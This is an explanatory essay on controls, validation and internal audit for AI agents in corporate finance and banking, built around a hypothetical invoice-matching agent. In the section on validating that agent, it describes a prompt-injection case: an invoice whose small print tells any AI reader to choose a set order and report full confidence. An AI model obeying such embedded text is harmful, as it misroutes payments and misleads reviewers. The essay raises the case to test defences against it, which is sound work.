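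Under the standard, a control can be effective despite some deviations, because internal control can offer reasonable assurance but not certainty. COSO similarly expects companies to set acceptable ranges for an AI system's accuracy, data leakage and other qualities, and to rely less on a single pass-or-fail measure.

The auditing shortcut that the PCAOB calls benchmarking fits generative AI badly. It lets an auditor test an entirely automated control once and rely on that result in later years, provided the program has not changed and the general controls over the company's systems remain effective. Benchmarking suits a stable program, such as a purchased package whose code the company cannot alter. An AI agent is a poor candidate if its vendor can update the model without notice, and a worse one if its answers vary between runs, because even an unchanged agent may not repeat the result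 that the auditor tested.

### Precision and the reviewer's information

Managers often review totals instead of individual transactions. For example, a controller might compare each account with its budget every month and investigate differences above $50,000. Whether this review is an adequate control depends on its precision, meaning how small an error it would reliably catch. Under AS 2201, some company-wide reviews are precise enough to address a risk on their own, while others can only indicate that a lower-level control may have failed.

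The controller's review would probably catch a missing accrual of $80,000, but it would not catch the 40 wrong matches. At an average of $3,000 each, they misplace $120,000 in total, but if they are spread over 30 accounts, each account is off by about $4,000. Lowering the limit to $3,000 might reveal some of them, but it would also flag so many harmless differences that the controller would have little time to investigate any properly.

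A reviewer also depends on the information the review starts with. When auditors use information that the company produced, the PCAOB requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over these, and to consider whether it is detailed enough. Suppose suppliers send 2,000 invoices, and the agent posts 1,850 and gives the clerk a list of 148 exceptions. Two invoices are missing, and the clerk cannot discover this from the list, even by checking all 148 perfectly. Someone has to compare the total number of invoices posted and listed with the number that suppliers sent.

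AS 1105 also treats original documents as more reliable than converted copies, and evidence from knowledgeable outsiders as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The supplier's invoice is therefore better evidence than the agent's summary of it. If the invoice arrived electronically, the auditor must understand how the company received and handled it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls over that process.

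### How a deficiency becomes a material weakness

A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A significant deficiency is more serious and deserves the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. The most serious is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Several smaller deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness.

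Under AS 2201, the severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting misstatement could be, not on whether a misstatement has happened. Suppose the auditor treats $2 million as material and finds that the clerk has been approving matches without opening any invoices. At a 2% error rate, about $1.4 million of the year's $72 million would go to the wrong orders. Many of these errors would only move costs between departments, which might not affect the published accounts. But if a vendor update doubled the error rate, the total would reach $2.9 million, and some errors could be duplicate payments or running costs wrongly recorded as assets. The auditor would have to judge whether a material misstatement was reasonably possible.

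Another control might compensate for the deficiency, such as a monthly comparison of the company's records with suppliers' statements, which would probably reveal duplicate payments. The comparison reduces the severity of the deficiency only if it is precise enough to catch an error that could be material. The controller's $50,000 limit would be hard to defend as precise enough if errors could add up across many accounts.

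If a company has even a single material weakness, management cannot call its financial controls effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them even if the accounts are correct. This gives companies a reason to treat AI faults as purely technical problems. KPMG advises them to consider, whenever they correct an AI system used in a control, whether the fault also revealed a control deficiency. A systems team that rewrites the agent's prompt after a run of bad matches may fix the software without telling anyone that the clerk's review missed them all.

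### The auditing rules in 2026

AS 2201 dates from 2007, and neither it nor AS 1105 has a separate test for generative AI. The PCAOB has amended AS 1105 for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, because auditors increasingly analyze data with technology and might otherwise give opinions without enough evidence. Changes to AS 2201 take effect on December 15, 2026, as part of a PCAOB package on quality control at audit firms. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the package final approval in early November. The changes to AS 2201 amend a paragraph on planning and add a new paragraph, so the tests of design and operation are unchanged.

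A proposal that the SEC published in May 2026 could matter more. Ho, in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, writes that only "large accelerated filers" would still need an auditor's opinion on their controls, and that the threshold for this group would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares. The SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies that now need the opinion would no longer need it, as quoted in the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that exemption would become the default for about 81% of all domestic companies in the SEC's analysis.

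Management at the exempt companies would still have to assess its controls, and executives would still have to certify the accounts. But no outside auditor would have to give an opinion on whether the clerk's review works. The company's own tests would matter more, and the people running them would have less reason to expect anyone to check their work.

### Guidance, requirements and paperwork

Accounting firms differ on how much the 2026 guidance requires. EY describes it as requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments, in addition to checks on final outputs. KPMG stresses that it is neither a new framework nor an update to the 2013 one, and that it does not set required control expectations or list every risk. The guidance supports KPMG's reading, since it calls for companies to document their work in proportion to its significance and regulatory exposure. A company could have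 sound controls under the 2013 framework without following the guidance, or have a material weakness despite following every suggestion in it.

A more practical objection is that documentation can take time away from the review. If the clerk must spend one minute filling in a form for each of the 2,000 matches, the forms take 33 hours a month. Because the manager sees the forms but not the checking, a clerk who is short of time may fill them in without looking at the invoices, which would improve the records while making the review worse.

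COSO replies that the goal is "traceability, not paperwork". Records should show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without undermining the efficiency that made the AI worth using. This is sensible, but each company must still decide how much is enough. AS 1105 offers some help by stating that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Two thousand ticked boxes are weak evidence, even if the company stores them well. Automatically logging which documents the clerk opened takes no extra time, and a colleague will learn more by repeating 30 of the clerk's checks than by counting the ticks.

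### The invoice match as a written control

Putting all this together, the company could write the following control for its invoices. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | What the control requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To match each invoice to the order that it bills for |
| Owner | The accounts payable manager, with the clerk performing the checks |
| Frequency | Every working day, finishing before the controller approves the month's entries |
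| Threshold | The agent posts a match only if its confidence is at least 95% and the supplier has just one open order |
| Check | For all other matches, the clerk opens the original invoice and the order, compares supplier, quantity, price and delivery address, and asks the buyer if in doubt |
| Sample | The clerk does the same for 100 random matches that the agent posted that month |
| Completeness | The manager compares the number of invoices received with the number posted or sent to the clerk |
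| Record | The proposed order, the agent's version, and the clerk's decision, reason, name and date |
| Changes | The manager and the controller both approve any new threshold, which the systems administrator then sets, and the clerk checks an extra sample |
| Escalation | If the sample contains three or more errors, the manager stops automatic posting and tells the controller |

The trucking firm has two open orders, so its invoice goes to the clerk, who compares the delivery address and corrects the match. If the controller asks about it two months later, the record shows what the clerk changed and why.

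Suppose the clerk's queue consists of the 400 invoices from suppliers with several open orders, which contain 30 of the 40 errors. Checking them takes 20 hours, the random sample takes five, and recording all 500 checks at 30 seconds each takes about four. That totals about 29 hours, the same as when the clerk fully checked those 400 invoices and glanced at the other 1,600. The company loses the glances, which might have caught a few glaring mistakes, but gains records and a sample that it can test.

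The 1,600 invoices that the agent posts contain only ten errors, so a sample of 100 will usually contain one or none. The sample is meant to detect a change in the error rate. If a vendor update made 5% of the agent's matches wrong, the sample would contain about five errors, and the manager would stop automatic posting. The clerk's 400 full checks cannot detect such a change, because they cover invoices that the company picked for their higher risk. Under AS 1105, auditors cannot project results from specially selected items to the remaining items.

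Under COSO's definition, the company relies on the agent for the 1,600 invoices the agent posts automatically, so it needs the fuller evidence for those, including the prompt and configuration. The company also needs a good reason for the 95% threshold. If that figure came from the vendor's sales material, the clerk and the manager could follow the control exactly without knowing how often the agent is wrong when it reports 95% confidence.

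## The view that the AI system should be independently validated before use

On this view, people who did not build an AI system should test it before anyone relies on it, and the company should use the results to decide how far to trust it. For example, to check the 95% threshold in the invoice control, the testers would take a large batch of old invoices, pick out those where the agent reported about 95% confidence, and count the correct matches. If 190 out of 200 are correct, the score is accurate, but if only 170 are correct, the agent makes three times as many errors at that score as the company expects.

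People who hold this view argue that if a company cannot read every output, it needs a reason to trust the ones it skips. Testing can also remove many errors at once, because a machine's errors often share a cause. If the agent never receives the delivery address, it may get the trucking firm's invoices wrong every month, and the clerk will correct them each time. A tester who notices the missing address can prevent these errors before the first entry reaches the books.

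The testers should be independent because builders tend to test for the problems they have already thought of. A developer who has spent two months adjusting the agent to last year's invoices may test it on those same invoices, where it now does well, and may leave out the faxed ones because they are known to be messy. Neither choice is dishonest, but the developer wants the agent to go live, and someone with no stake in the launch is more likely to include the faxed invoices in the test.

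### Model risk management in banks

Banks have the longest experience with this approach, because many of their models produce answers that a reviewer cannot check individually. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 2% chance of default, and the applicant defaults. The estimate may still have been right, since two in every hundred such borrowers would be expected to default. A reviewer needs the results of many such loans to tell whether 2% was a good estimate.

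In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. It covered both flawed models and sound models that people misuse, for example by scoring small businesses with a model built for mortgages.

A bank that follows this approach keeps an inventory of its models, recording what each one is for, who owns it and when someone last tested it. Most banks then sort the models into tiers by importance, so a model that approves mortgages gets the fullest testing, while one that forecasts help desk calls may get a short review.

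SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. In the first, validators check conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. For a credit model, they ask why each factor should predict default and where the data came from. A model fitted only to data from years of economic growth may treat almost everybody as a safe borrower.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. Suppose 310 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30. But a recession makes many people default at once, so the validators have to work out how much of the excess the economy explains before they attribute any of it to errors in the model.

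After the bank approves the model, staff keep checking whether new applicants resemble the people in the original data. They may also compare the model's estimates with those of a different model.

The unifying principle in SR 11-7 was effective challenge, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on the validator's incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives. One who has never worked in lending may not know which questions to ask, and one whose reports nobody has to answer has no influence. Developers could still do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically.

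Validators who are formally independent also need enough influence to make the business wait, which JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers lacked in 2012. The bank's traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that year, a few months after it adopted a new model for measuring the risk of their positions. Its inquiry found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two rates where the modeler had meant to use their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The reviewers had approved the model after limited testing, and the inquiry found signs that they had hurried under pressure from the business.

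### What the US agencies changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

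The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The word "complex" was not in the 2011 definition, so some banks may now remove simpler models from their inventories.

The guidance is also less demanding than its predecessor. The agencies dropped the annual review of every model, the detailed list of tasks for internal audit, and the more specific expectations about whom validators report to, but kept the principle of independence. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusually many or complex models. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize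 a bank for ignoring it.

Most importantly for AI-assisted work, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is reasonable not to write detailed rules that might soon be out of date, but novelty doesn't justify less testing, since people usually test a new machine more carefully than an old one. The exclusion therefore doesn't count against the view, though it leaves the best-known rules for independent validation no longer covering the systems that companies are now most eager to use.

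The three agencies said they would soon issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Nearly three months later, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. CRA expects banks that build sound tiering and vendor oversight now to deploy AI faster and more safely than banks that treat model risk as a compliance exercise. This is plausible, though CRA sells advice on the subject.

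Commentators disagree about how much the gap matters. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. It says that every existing function, from procurement and records management to legal and internal audit, should govern the agents. That may be right, but when several departments share responsibility for an agent, each may assume that another has tested it. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for AI but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

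### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated November 4, for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The title is misleading because the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for what federal law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance remains the reference for other models.

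The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. Banks need not even use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the document shows what examiners may consider. A bank that expects an examiner to ask how it tested an AI agent still has a good reason to prepare an answer.

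The framework has sixteen components and includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the AI, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

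This example fits awkwardly with the April guidance, which sorts systems by the kind of calculation they perform. Its definition of a model generally excludes software that follows fixed rules, however much money the software can move. A company deciding what to test first would do better to sort systems by the damage they could do, as the November framework does.

Morrison Foerster says the classification could depend on factors such as whether anyone can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, and how far the system's permissions extend. By these measures, an agent that drafts an accounting entry is less risky than one that pays a supplier, because an accountant can reverse an entry but the company may never recover a payment.

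The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, as the clerk does for invoices from suppliers with several open orders. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, like the manager who can stop automatic posting after a bad sample. To be useful under the framework, a human on the loop should have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. A manager who sees the sample only after treasury has paid the month's suppliers has the authority but can no longer stop those payments.

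The framework draws on some principles of the bank model rules for AI rather than extending them wholesale. Banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the use, so the work may be less independent for minor uses. Relevant considerations include how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and whether it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For example, an invoice agent that is right 98% of the time could pay a fraudulent $400,000 bill with little change to its average accuracy.

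The OCC groups model risk management with the controls. Assurance has a separate heading, which includes testing, documentation, vendor risk, and a component on internal audit and independent challenge. This largely matches the usual division between validators and auditors, except that testing also appears under assurance.

(The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a footnote states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. For its own document, then, the agency relied on the signer.)

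### State and foreign regulators

The OCC supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The playbook appeared in September, before the OCC's framework. The playbook matters because most US banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so they have the least to gain from the April guidance. A small bank is also more likely to rent its AI from a vendor and less likely to have a validation team, so an examiner's questions may be the first outside test of its arrangements.

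CRA describe international approaches as increasingly divergent, and the differences affect what a bank must validate. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It makes independent validation one of five principles, and its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs. Canada's federal financial supervisor published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI methods. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents. Firms would list their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

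The table compares how each set of rules would treat an AI system that drafts memos recommending loans.

| Rules | Status | Would they cover the memo system? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) | Withdrawn in April 2026 | Doubtful, because a model's output had to be quantitative |
| US guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2) | Current, without enforceable standards | No, because it excludes generative AI |
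| OCC framework of November 2026 | Current, for examiners only | Yes, with scrutiny that depends on the consequences |
| UK statement SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Probably, because outputs may be qualitative |
| Canadian Guideline E-23 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Yes, because it includes AI methods |
| Singapore's guidelines | As proposed in November 2025 | Yes, because they include generative AI |

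A bank could therefore use one memo system in its New York and London offices and find that only the British regulator's model rules apply to the system.

### Whether a drafted memo is a model output

Suppose a loan officer asks an AI system to draft a memo on a $2 million loan to a chain of bakeries. The draft describes the chain's sales as stable but doesn't mention that one supermarket buys 60% of its bread. The officer misses the omission, and the credit committee approves the loan.

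There are decent reasons not to call the drafted memo a model output. A credit model's estimate can turn out too high or too low, but there is no single correct memo to compare the draft with. The officer was supposed to read the draft and would have been responsible for a badly written memo in any case. And if every drafted document counted as a model output, a large bank's inventory might grow from a few hundred models to many thousands of uses, leaving validators less time for the model that approves mortgages.

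Leaving the system out of validation is hard to justify because its memo served the same purpose as an estimate: it gave the committee an assessment of the loan's risk. If the system had reported a 2% chance of default, the bank's validators would have wanted to know how accurate that figure was. It would be odd if the bank could avoid that question by asking for the assessment in words.

Validators can also test text, though this takes more work. They might take 100 old loan files in which experienced officers have identified 200 serious risks, have the system draft a memo for each file, and count the risks the drafts omit. If the drafts omit 30, the system misses 15% of the serious risks in these files, and a credit committee should know that. Officers may disagree about which risks are serious, so the validators need written marking rules and a second marker. The result is less exact than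 a count of defaults because it depends on these judgments, but the bank gets it in weeks, whereas loans can take years to default.

How someone will use the memo therefore matters more than whether it meets a definition. The bakery memo needs validation, but a draft invitation to the staff picnic does not. The OCC's emphasis on consequences gives the right answer here, but its example could mislead a bank because the bakery memo is also an internal draft. A lending department that wants to avoid a long review has an incentive to describe its system as drafting assistance, so someone outside the department should assign the tier.

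### Whether anyone can validate a general-purpose system

A mortgage model is built for one task, but staff may use a general-purpose assistant to summarize contracts, write code and draft loan memos. No test could cover everything they might ask, so nobody can validate the assistant if that means showing it is fit for any use.

The usual reply is to validate each use. *Control 3.8*, an unofficial template for financial firms, shows how an inventory might record this. It lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, as a single model with three risk tiers. Tier 3, the lowest, covers internal productivity work. Tier 2 covers support for a business unit's decisions, and tier 1 covers anything that clients see or that forms part of lending. The template also prohibits some uses, such as unsupervised lending decisions.

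Under this arrangement, the bakery memo would belong in tier 1 and would need the test on old loan files, while a summary of a team meeting would need little testing. Good performance in one use is weak evidence of good performance in another. An assistant that summarizes meetings almost perfectly may still overlook a customer concentration in a set of accounts, because the assistant has to notice something that the documents never describe as a risk.

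Validation by use depends on people keeping to the tested uses. A bank might approve an assistant for summarizing meetings, and six months later a loan officer with a deadline might ask it for a credit memo, which it will produce. A written prohibition helps only if staff remember it, so technical limits are stronger. Morrison Foerster describes part of the OCC's framework under which a bank may document what a system is for, who may invoke it, which data it can reach and which actions it can take. An assistant without access to loan files is much harder to misuse in this way. Similarly, if an invoice agent cannot make payments, validators do not have to test how well it makes them.

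Conceptual soundness is harder to assess. Validators of a credit model can ask why income should predict default and get an answer. Nobody can give a comparable account of how a large language model, the kind of system that generates text, selected one purchase order over another. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but it may not describe what determined the match. Validators can still examine the design around the model, which is often the part a company can fix. They can check whether the model receives the delivery address, whether its instructions cover the case of two equal orders, and whether a doubtful match goes to a person.

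Validators have to rely mostly on test results to assess the model itself. This weakens the case for validation before use, because the results are a guide only to cases that resemble the ones tested. If a supplier introduces an unfamiliar template, validators would have to try it on a language model to find out how the model responds, whereas they might be able to predict the response of a system they understood.

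### What a company can test when the vendor holds the model

Most companies cannot examine the model, because a vendor runs it on its own computers and keeps the training data and code secret. SR 11-7 addressed a milder form of this problem for banks, which have long bought credit scores and pricing software from outside. It expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product and accepted that, without the code, they would have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The April 2026 guidance also covers the validation of vendors' products, but not generative AI products.

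Sensitivity analysis means changing one input and watching the output. A validator might give the invoice agent the trucking firm's invoice and the two open orders, then repeat the test with the orders listed in reverse. If the agent always chooses the first order on the list, it isn't using the delivery address. The test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the vendor's code. For a benchmark, the validator might run the same invoices through a simple program that matches on supplier, amount and address. The comparison would show whether the expensive agent does any better than the program.

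Vendors often supply their own test results, which help a company choose among products. But a vendor built the agent and has a strong interest in a good result, and its test invoices are unlikely to resemble those of a company whose trucking firm serves two sites. Certification by an outside laboratory removes the conflict of interest, but the laboratory's test invoices are also unlikely to resemble the company's, so the company still has to test the agent on its own.

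A company cannot rule out that a vendor trained the model on the public examples in a test, which would inflate its score. Nor can it tell from a test how next month's version will behave, and people disagree about how much to retest after an update. A contract can require notice of changes and let the customer keep an old version for some time, although a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. If the vendor refuses, the company can restrict the agent to work that people can easily reverse, or buy from someone else.

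### Validating the invoice agent

The accounts department isn't a bank, so bank rules don't apply to it. Even if they did, the April guidance would exclude the agent because it is agentic AI, and would also exclude a simple program that matched invoices by fixed rules. The company would validate the agent to find out whether to trust it.

Independent validation first requires a suitable tester. The systems administrator configured the agent, and the financial controller may be counting on the savings, so neither is well suited to test it. An analyst from another finance team or an outside consultant could do the work if the buyers explain how the suppliers bill. To have any influence, the tester needs the power to delay the launch, or at least a way to raise concerns directly with the chief financial officer, who can delay it.

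The company then writes down the permitted use. The agent may read invoices and orders, draft matches, and post a match if the confidence score is high enough. It may not change a supplier's bank details or release a payment. These limits put the agent in a middle tier, because a wrong match is usually reversible but could lead treasury to pay a bill twice.

The analyst draws 500 old invoices that the developers never used, including faxes and some duplicates, and finds the correct order for each. The books show which order a clerk chose last year, but the clerk may have been wrong, so the analyst asks the buyers about doubtful cases. At an average of six minutes per invoice, this takes 50 hours. Running the tests and writing the report take another 30.

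Suppose the agent makes ten errors, an overall error rate of 2%. The average hides a large difference, as the breakdown shows.

| Type of invoice | Invoices tested | Wrong matches | Error rate | Wrong matches with confidence of 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with one open order | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Supplier with several open orders | 100 | 8 | 8% | 6 |

The right-hand column matters most for the control. With the 95% threshold alone, the agent would have posted six of the eight wrong matches among suppliers with several orders. At 2,000 invoices a month, about 24 errors from these suppliers would be posted without the clerk seeing them. The company now has evidence for the other condition in its written control, that the supplier must have just one open order.

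Next, the analyst examines the eight wrong matches and finds that five involve orders for different sites. The agent had been receiving the supplier's billing address but not the delivery address. The developers add the missing field, and the analyst tests the new version on 100 fresh invoices from suppliers with several orders, since the developers have now seen the old ones. Three matches are wrong instead of eight, an improvement the clerk's corrections alone would not have produced. If that rate held, errors among the 400 such invoices each month would fall from about 32 to about 12, and the $4,800 trucking invoice would probably go to the warehouse without anyone's help.

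The analyst should also try to make the agent fail. A dishonest supplier could use small print on an invoice to instruct any AI system that reads it to choose a particular order and report full confidence. Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's framework lets banks treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. A test with ten doctored invoices would show whether the agent follows such instructions, which a sample of genuine invoices would not.

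The validation takes about 80 hours, plus the time for the retest. Once the agent is validated, the clerk can spend the 29 hours a month that the written control requires instead of the 100 that a full check takes. This saves 71 hours a month, so the company recovers the time spent on testing in five or six weeks. But if the vendor replaced the model every month and the analyst repeated the whole validation each time, testing and checking would take 109 hours a month, and the company would do better to have the clerk check all 2,000 invoices. At 20,000 invoices, a full check would take 1,000 hours a month and the validation would still take about 80, so the case for validation is much stronger in a large company.

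## The view that internal audit should give the assurance

Suppose the analyst who validated the invoice agent came from another finance team and did not build it. The analyst still reports, a few levels up, to the chief financial officer, who wants the savings. Most of the other people who check the agent's work also benefit from it. The clerk has less to prepare, the accounts payable manager can report lower costs, and the risk staff answer to executives who have promised the board results from AI. The board can therefore get a slightly too favorable account even if everyone is honest.

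People who want internal audit to give the assurance argue that it is the only function in the company that reports to the board and gains nothing from the agent's success. They expect auditors to find out whether the clerk and the analyst check invoices and test the agent as management describes, not to do this work themselves.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explains that the chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

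There is little direct evidence that the arrangement works. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, though some research exists on internal audit itself. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Their impression may be correct, but an audit can also reassure managers without removing any errors. The case for internal audit therefore depends mainly on its position in the company, which the profession's standards describe in detail.

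### Independence and objectivity

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, treat independence as a property of the audit department and objectivity as a property of each auditor.

To keep internal audit independent, its head (the "chief audit executive" in the standards) must report directly to the board. The board authorizes that person's appointment and removal and sometimes meets with them without senior managers present. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the department is still independent and disclose any incident that may have compromised its independence.

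Someone in management usually still handles internal audit's administration, such as expenses and office space. The standards recommend the chief executive for this. They warn about a chief audit executive reporting administratively to the chief financial officer while auditing treasury, which the chief financial officer runs. The warning applies to the invoices too, because the chief financial officer normally also runs accounts payable. That officer could not dismiss the chief audit executive, but could delay access to the agent's logs or argue for a smaller audit budget. The standards list restricted access and an inadequate budget as threats to independence.

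To stay objective, auditors must not accept gifts or favors that could affect their judgment. The standards also discourage evaluating auditors by the number of problems they find or the savings they impose on a department. An auditor whose bonus depended on savings in accounts payable would have the same interest in the agent as the department's manager has.

Auditors must also not assess activities they were previously responsible for. Under the standards, an auditor who was responsible for an activity within the past 12 months is presumed unable to assess it objectively. The reason is self-review bias, the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work. Suppose an accountant helped write the agent's instructions in March and moved to internal audit in June. If the instructions leave out credit notes because the accountant didn't think of them, the accountant is unlikely to notice the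 omission in an audit that October.

The rule has a drawback, since the accountant may know more about the agent than anyone else in the audit department. The accountant can explain the agent to the colleagues who audit it, but should not test it or judge the results. The twelve-month limit is rough. Someone who spent two years building the agent may still feel protective of it after twelve months, and under the standards, auditors should use judgment in such cases.

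Formal independence does not guarantee that auditors will resist pressure. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit. An auditor who hopes to become a finance manager next year has a reason to be lenient with the finance department, even if the reporting lines are perfect.

### When the evidence is sufficient

Auditors need evidence as well as independence, because an independent opinion may still be a guess. The standards require them to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information. Information is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, when other evidence corroborates it, or when it comes from a well-controlled system. As in a financial audit, the manager's word that the clerk checks every match is therefore weaker evidence than the system's log or the supplier's invoice.

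Audit evidence is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Nobody could do that from a note such as "reviewed a selection of invoices, no problems noted", because it doesn't show which invoices the auditor checked or what counted as a problem. The auditor could meet the standard by listing the invoice numbers, how they were chosen, which documents were compared and what each comparison showed.

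A repeatable test can still use too small a sample. Two auditors could check the same ten invoices, find nothing wrong and agree that the review works, even though ten invoices would usually contain no errors for the clerk to miss. The standards leave the sample size to the auditor's judgment, but they call for a sample that is as representative as possible and suggest testing every item where software allows it.

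### Approving AI before launch or testing it afterwards

People who want a strong role for internal audit disagree about when it should act. Some would require auditors to approve each important use of AI before it starts, while others would have them only give advice beforehand and test management's checks afterwards.

The best argument for approval is that audits often come too late. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, writes that internal audit often finds AI errors after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. Schuett reports the same complaint about internal audit in other industries. Suppose the invoice agent goes live in January without the delivery address, and the yearly audit of accounts payable takes place in October. At 40 wrong matches a month, there could be 360 by then. Accountants can correct most of those entries, but the company may not recover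 a bill it paid twice. Managers under pressure to launch can also ignore advice, but they cannot launch without a required signature.

The best argument for testing afterwards is that an auditor who approves a system must later judge their own decision. If the agent turns out badly, the auditor must either criticize the approval or find reasons to excuse it. The standards define advisory work as advice given without taking on management's responsibilities, and deciding whether a system may launch looks very much like one of them. If all three auditors in a department helped approve the agent, there might be nobody free to audit it for a year, and the company would have to hire an outside firm.

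Approval before launch also comes too early to show whether staff will keep following the review procedure. An auditor can see in December that the procedure requires the clerk to open each invoice, but only months of use will show whether the clerk still does so at the end of a busy quarter. In the meantime, staff may take the approval as a sign that the agent is safe and check its work less carefully.

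Professional guidance generally supports early involvement without a veto. Accounting Today's *Internal audit's role in guiding AI responsibly* recommends that auditors test controls while a system is still being designed, by running unusual cases and sensitive inputs, and again once it is in use. It does not propose giving auditors a power of approval. An older code for British financial firms from the Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, lets internal audit examine any part of a company but says that auditors should not second-guess the board's decisions.

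A readiness review is a reasonable middle course. A few weeks before the launch, auditors would examine the plan and write a short report on what is in place and what is missing. For the invoice agent, they might ask:

- Has someone independent validated the agent, and on the company's own invoices?
- Does the clerk have 29 hours a month for the checks, and who does them when the clerk is away?
- Can the manager stop automatic posting before treasury pays the suppliers?
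- Will the system keep a record of what the agent proposed and what the clerk changed?

The manager would then decide whether to launch, and would record the reason for going ahead despite any open gap. If a serious gap remained, the chief audit executive could tell the board. This gives the auditors some influence but leaves the launch decision to the manager. Before a later audit, the chief audit executive would have to confirm that the earlier advice does not compromise it, and should preferably assign people who did not give that advice.

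A readiness review can still become an approval in practice. If managers learn that the board always sides with the auditors, they will wait for a clean report before every launch, and the auditors will have a veto even though no rule gives them one. Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting specific gaps instead of an overall "ready" or "not ready". Readiness reviews for 60 new uses of AI a year would fully occupy a small audit department, so auditors should choose the uses that could do the most damage.

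### An audit of the invoice review

The IIA's Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework helps auditors plan this work. *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing*, also from the IIA, describes the framework as practical guidance on the governance, management and auditing of AI, which auditors can use to assess a company's AI strategy, the maturity of its governance and its AI-related risks. For the invoices, governance includes who decided that an agent could post entries, and management includes how the clerk and the manager control the agent every day. An October audit of the clerk's September work might go as follows, with illustrative numbers.

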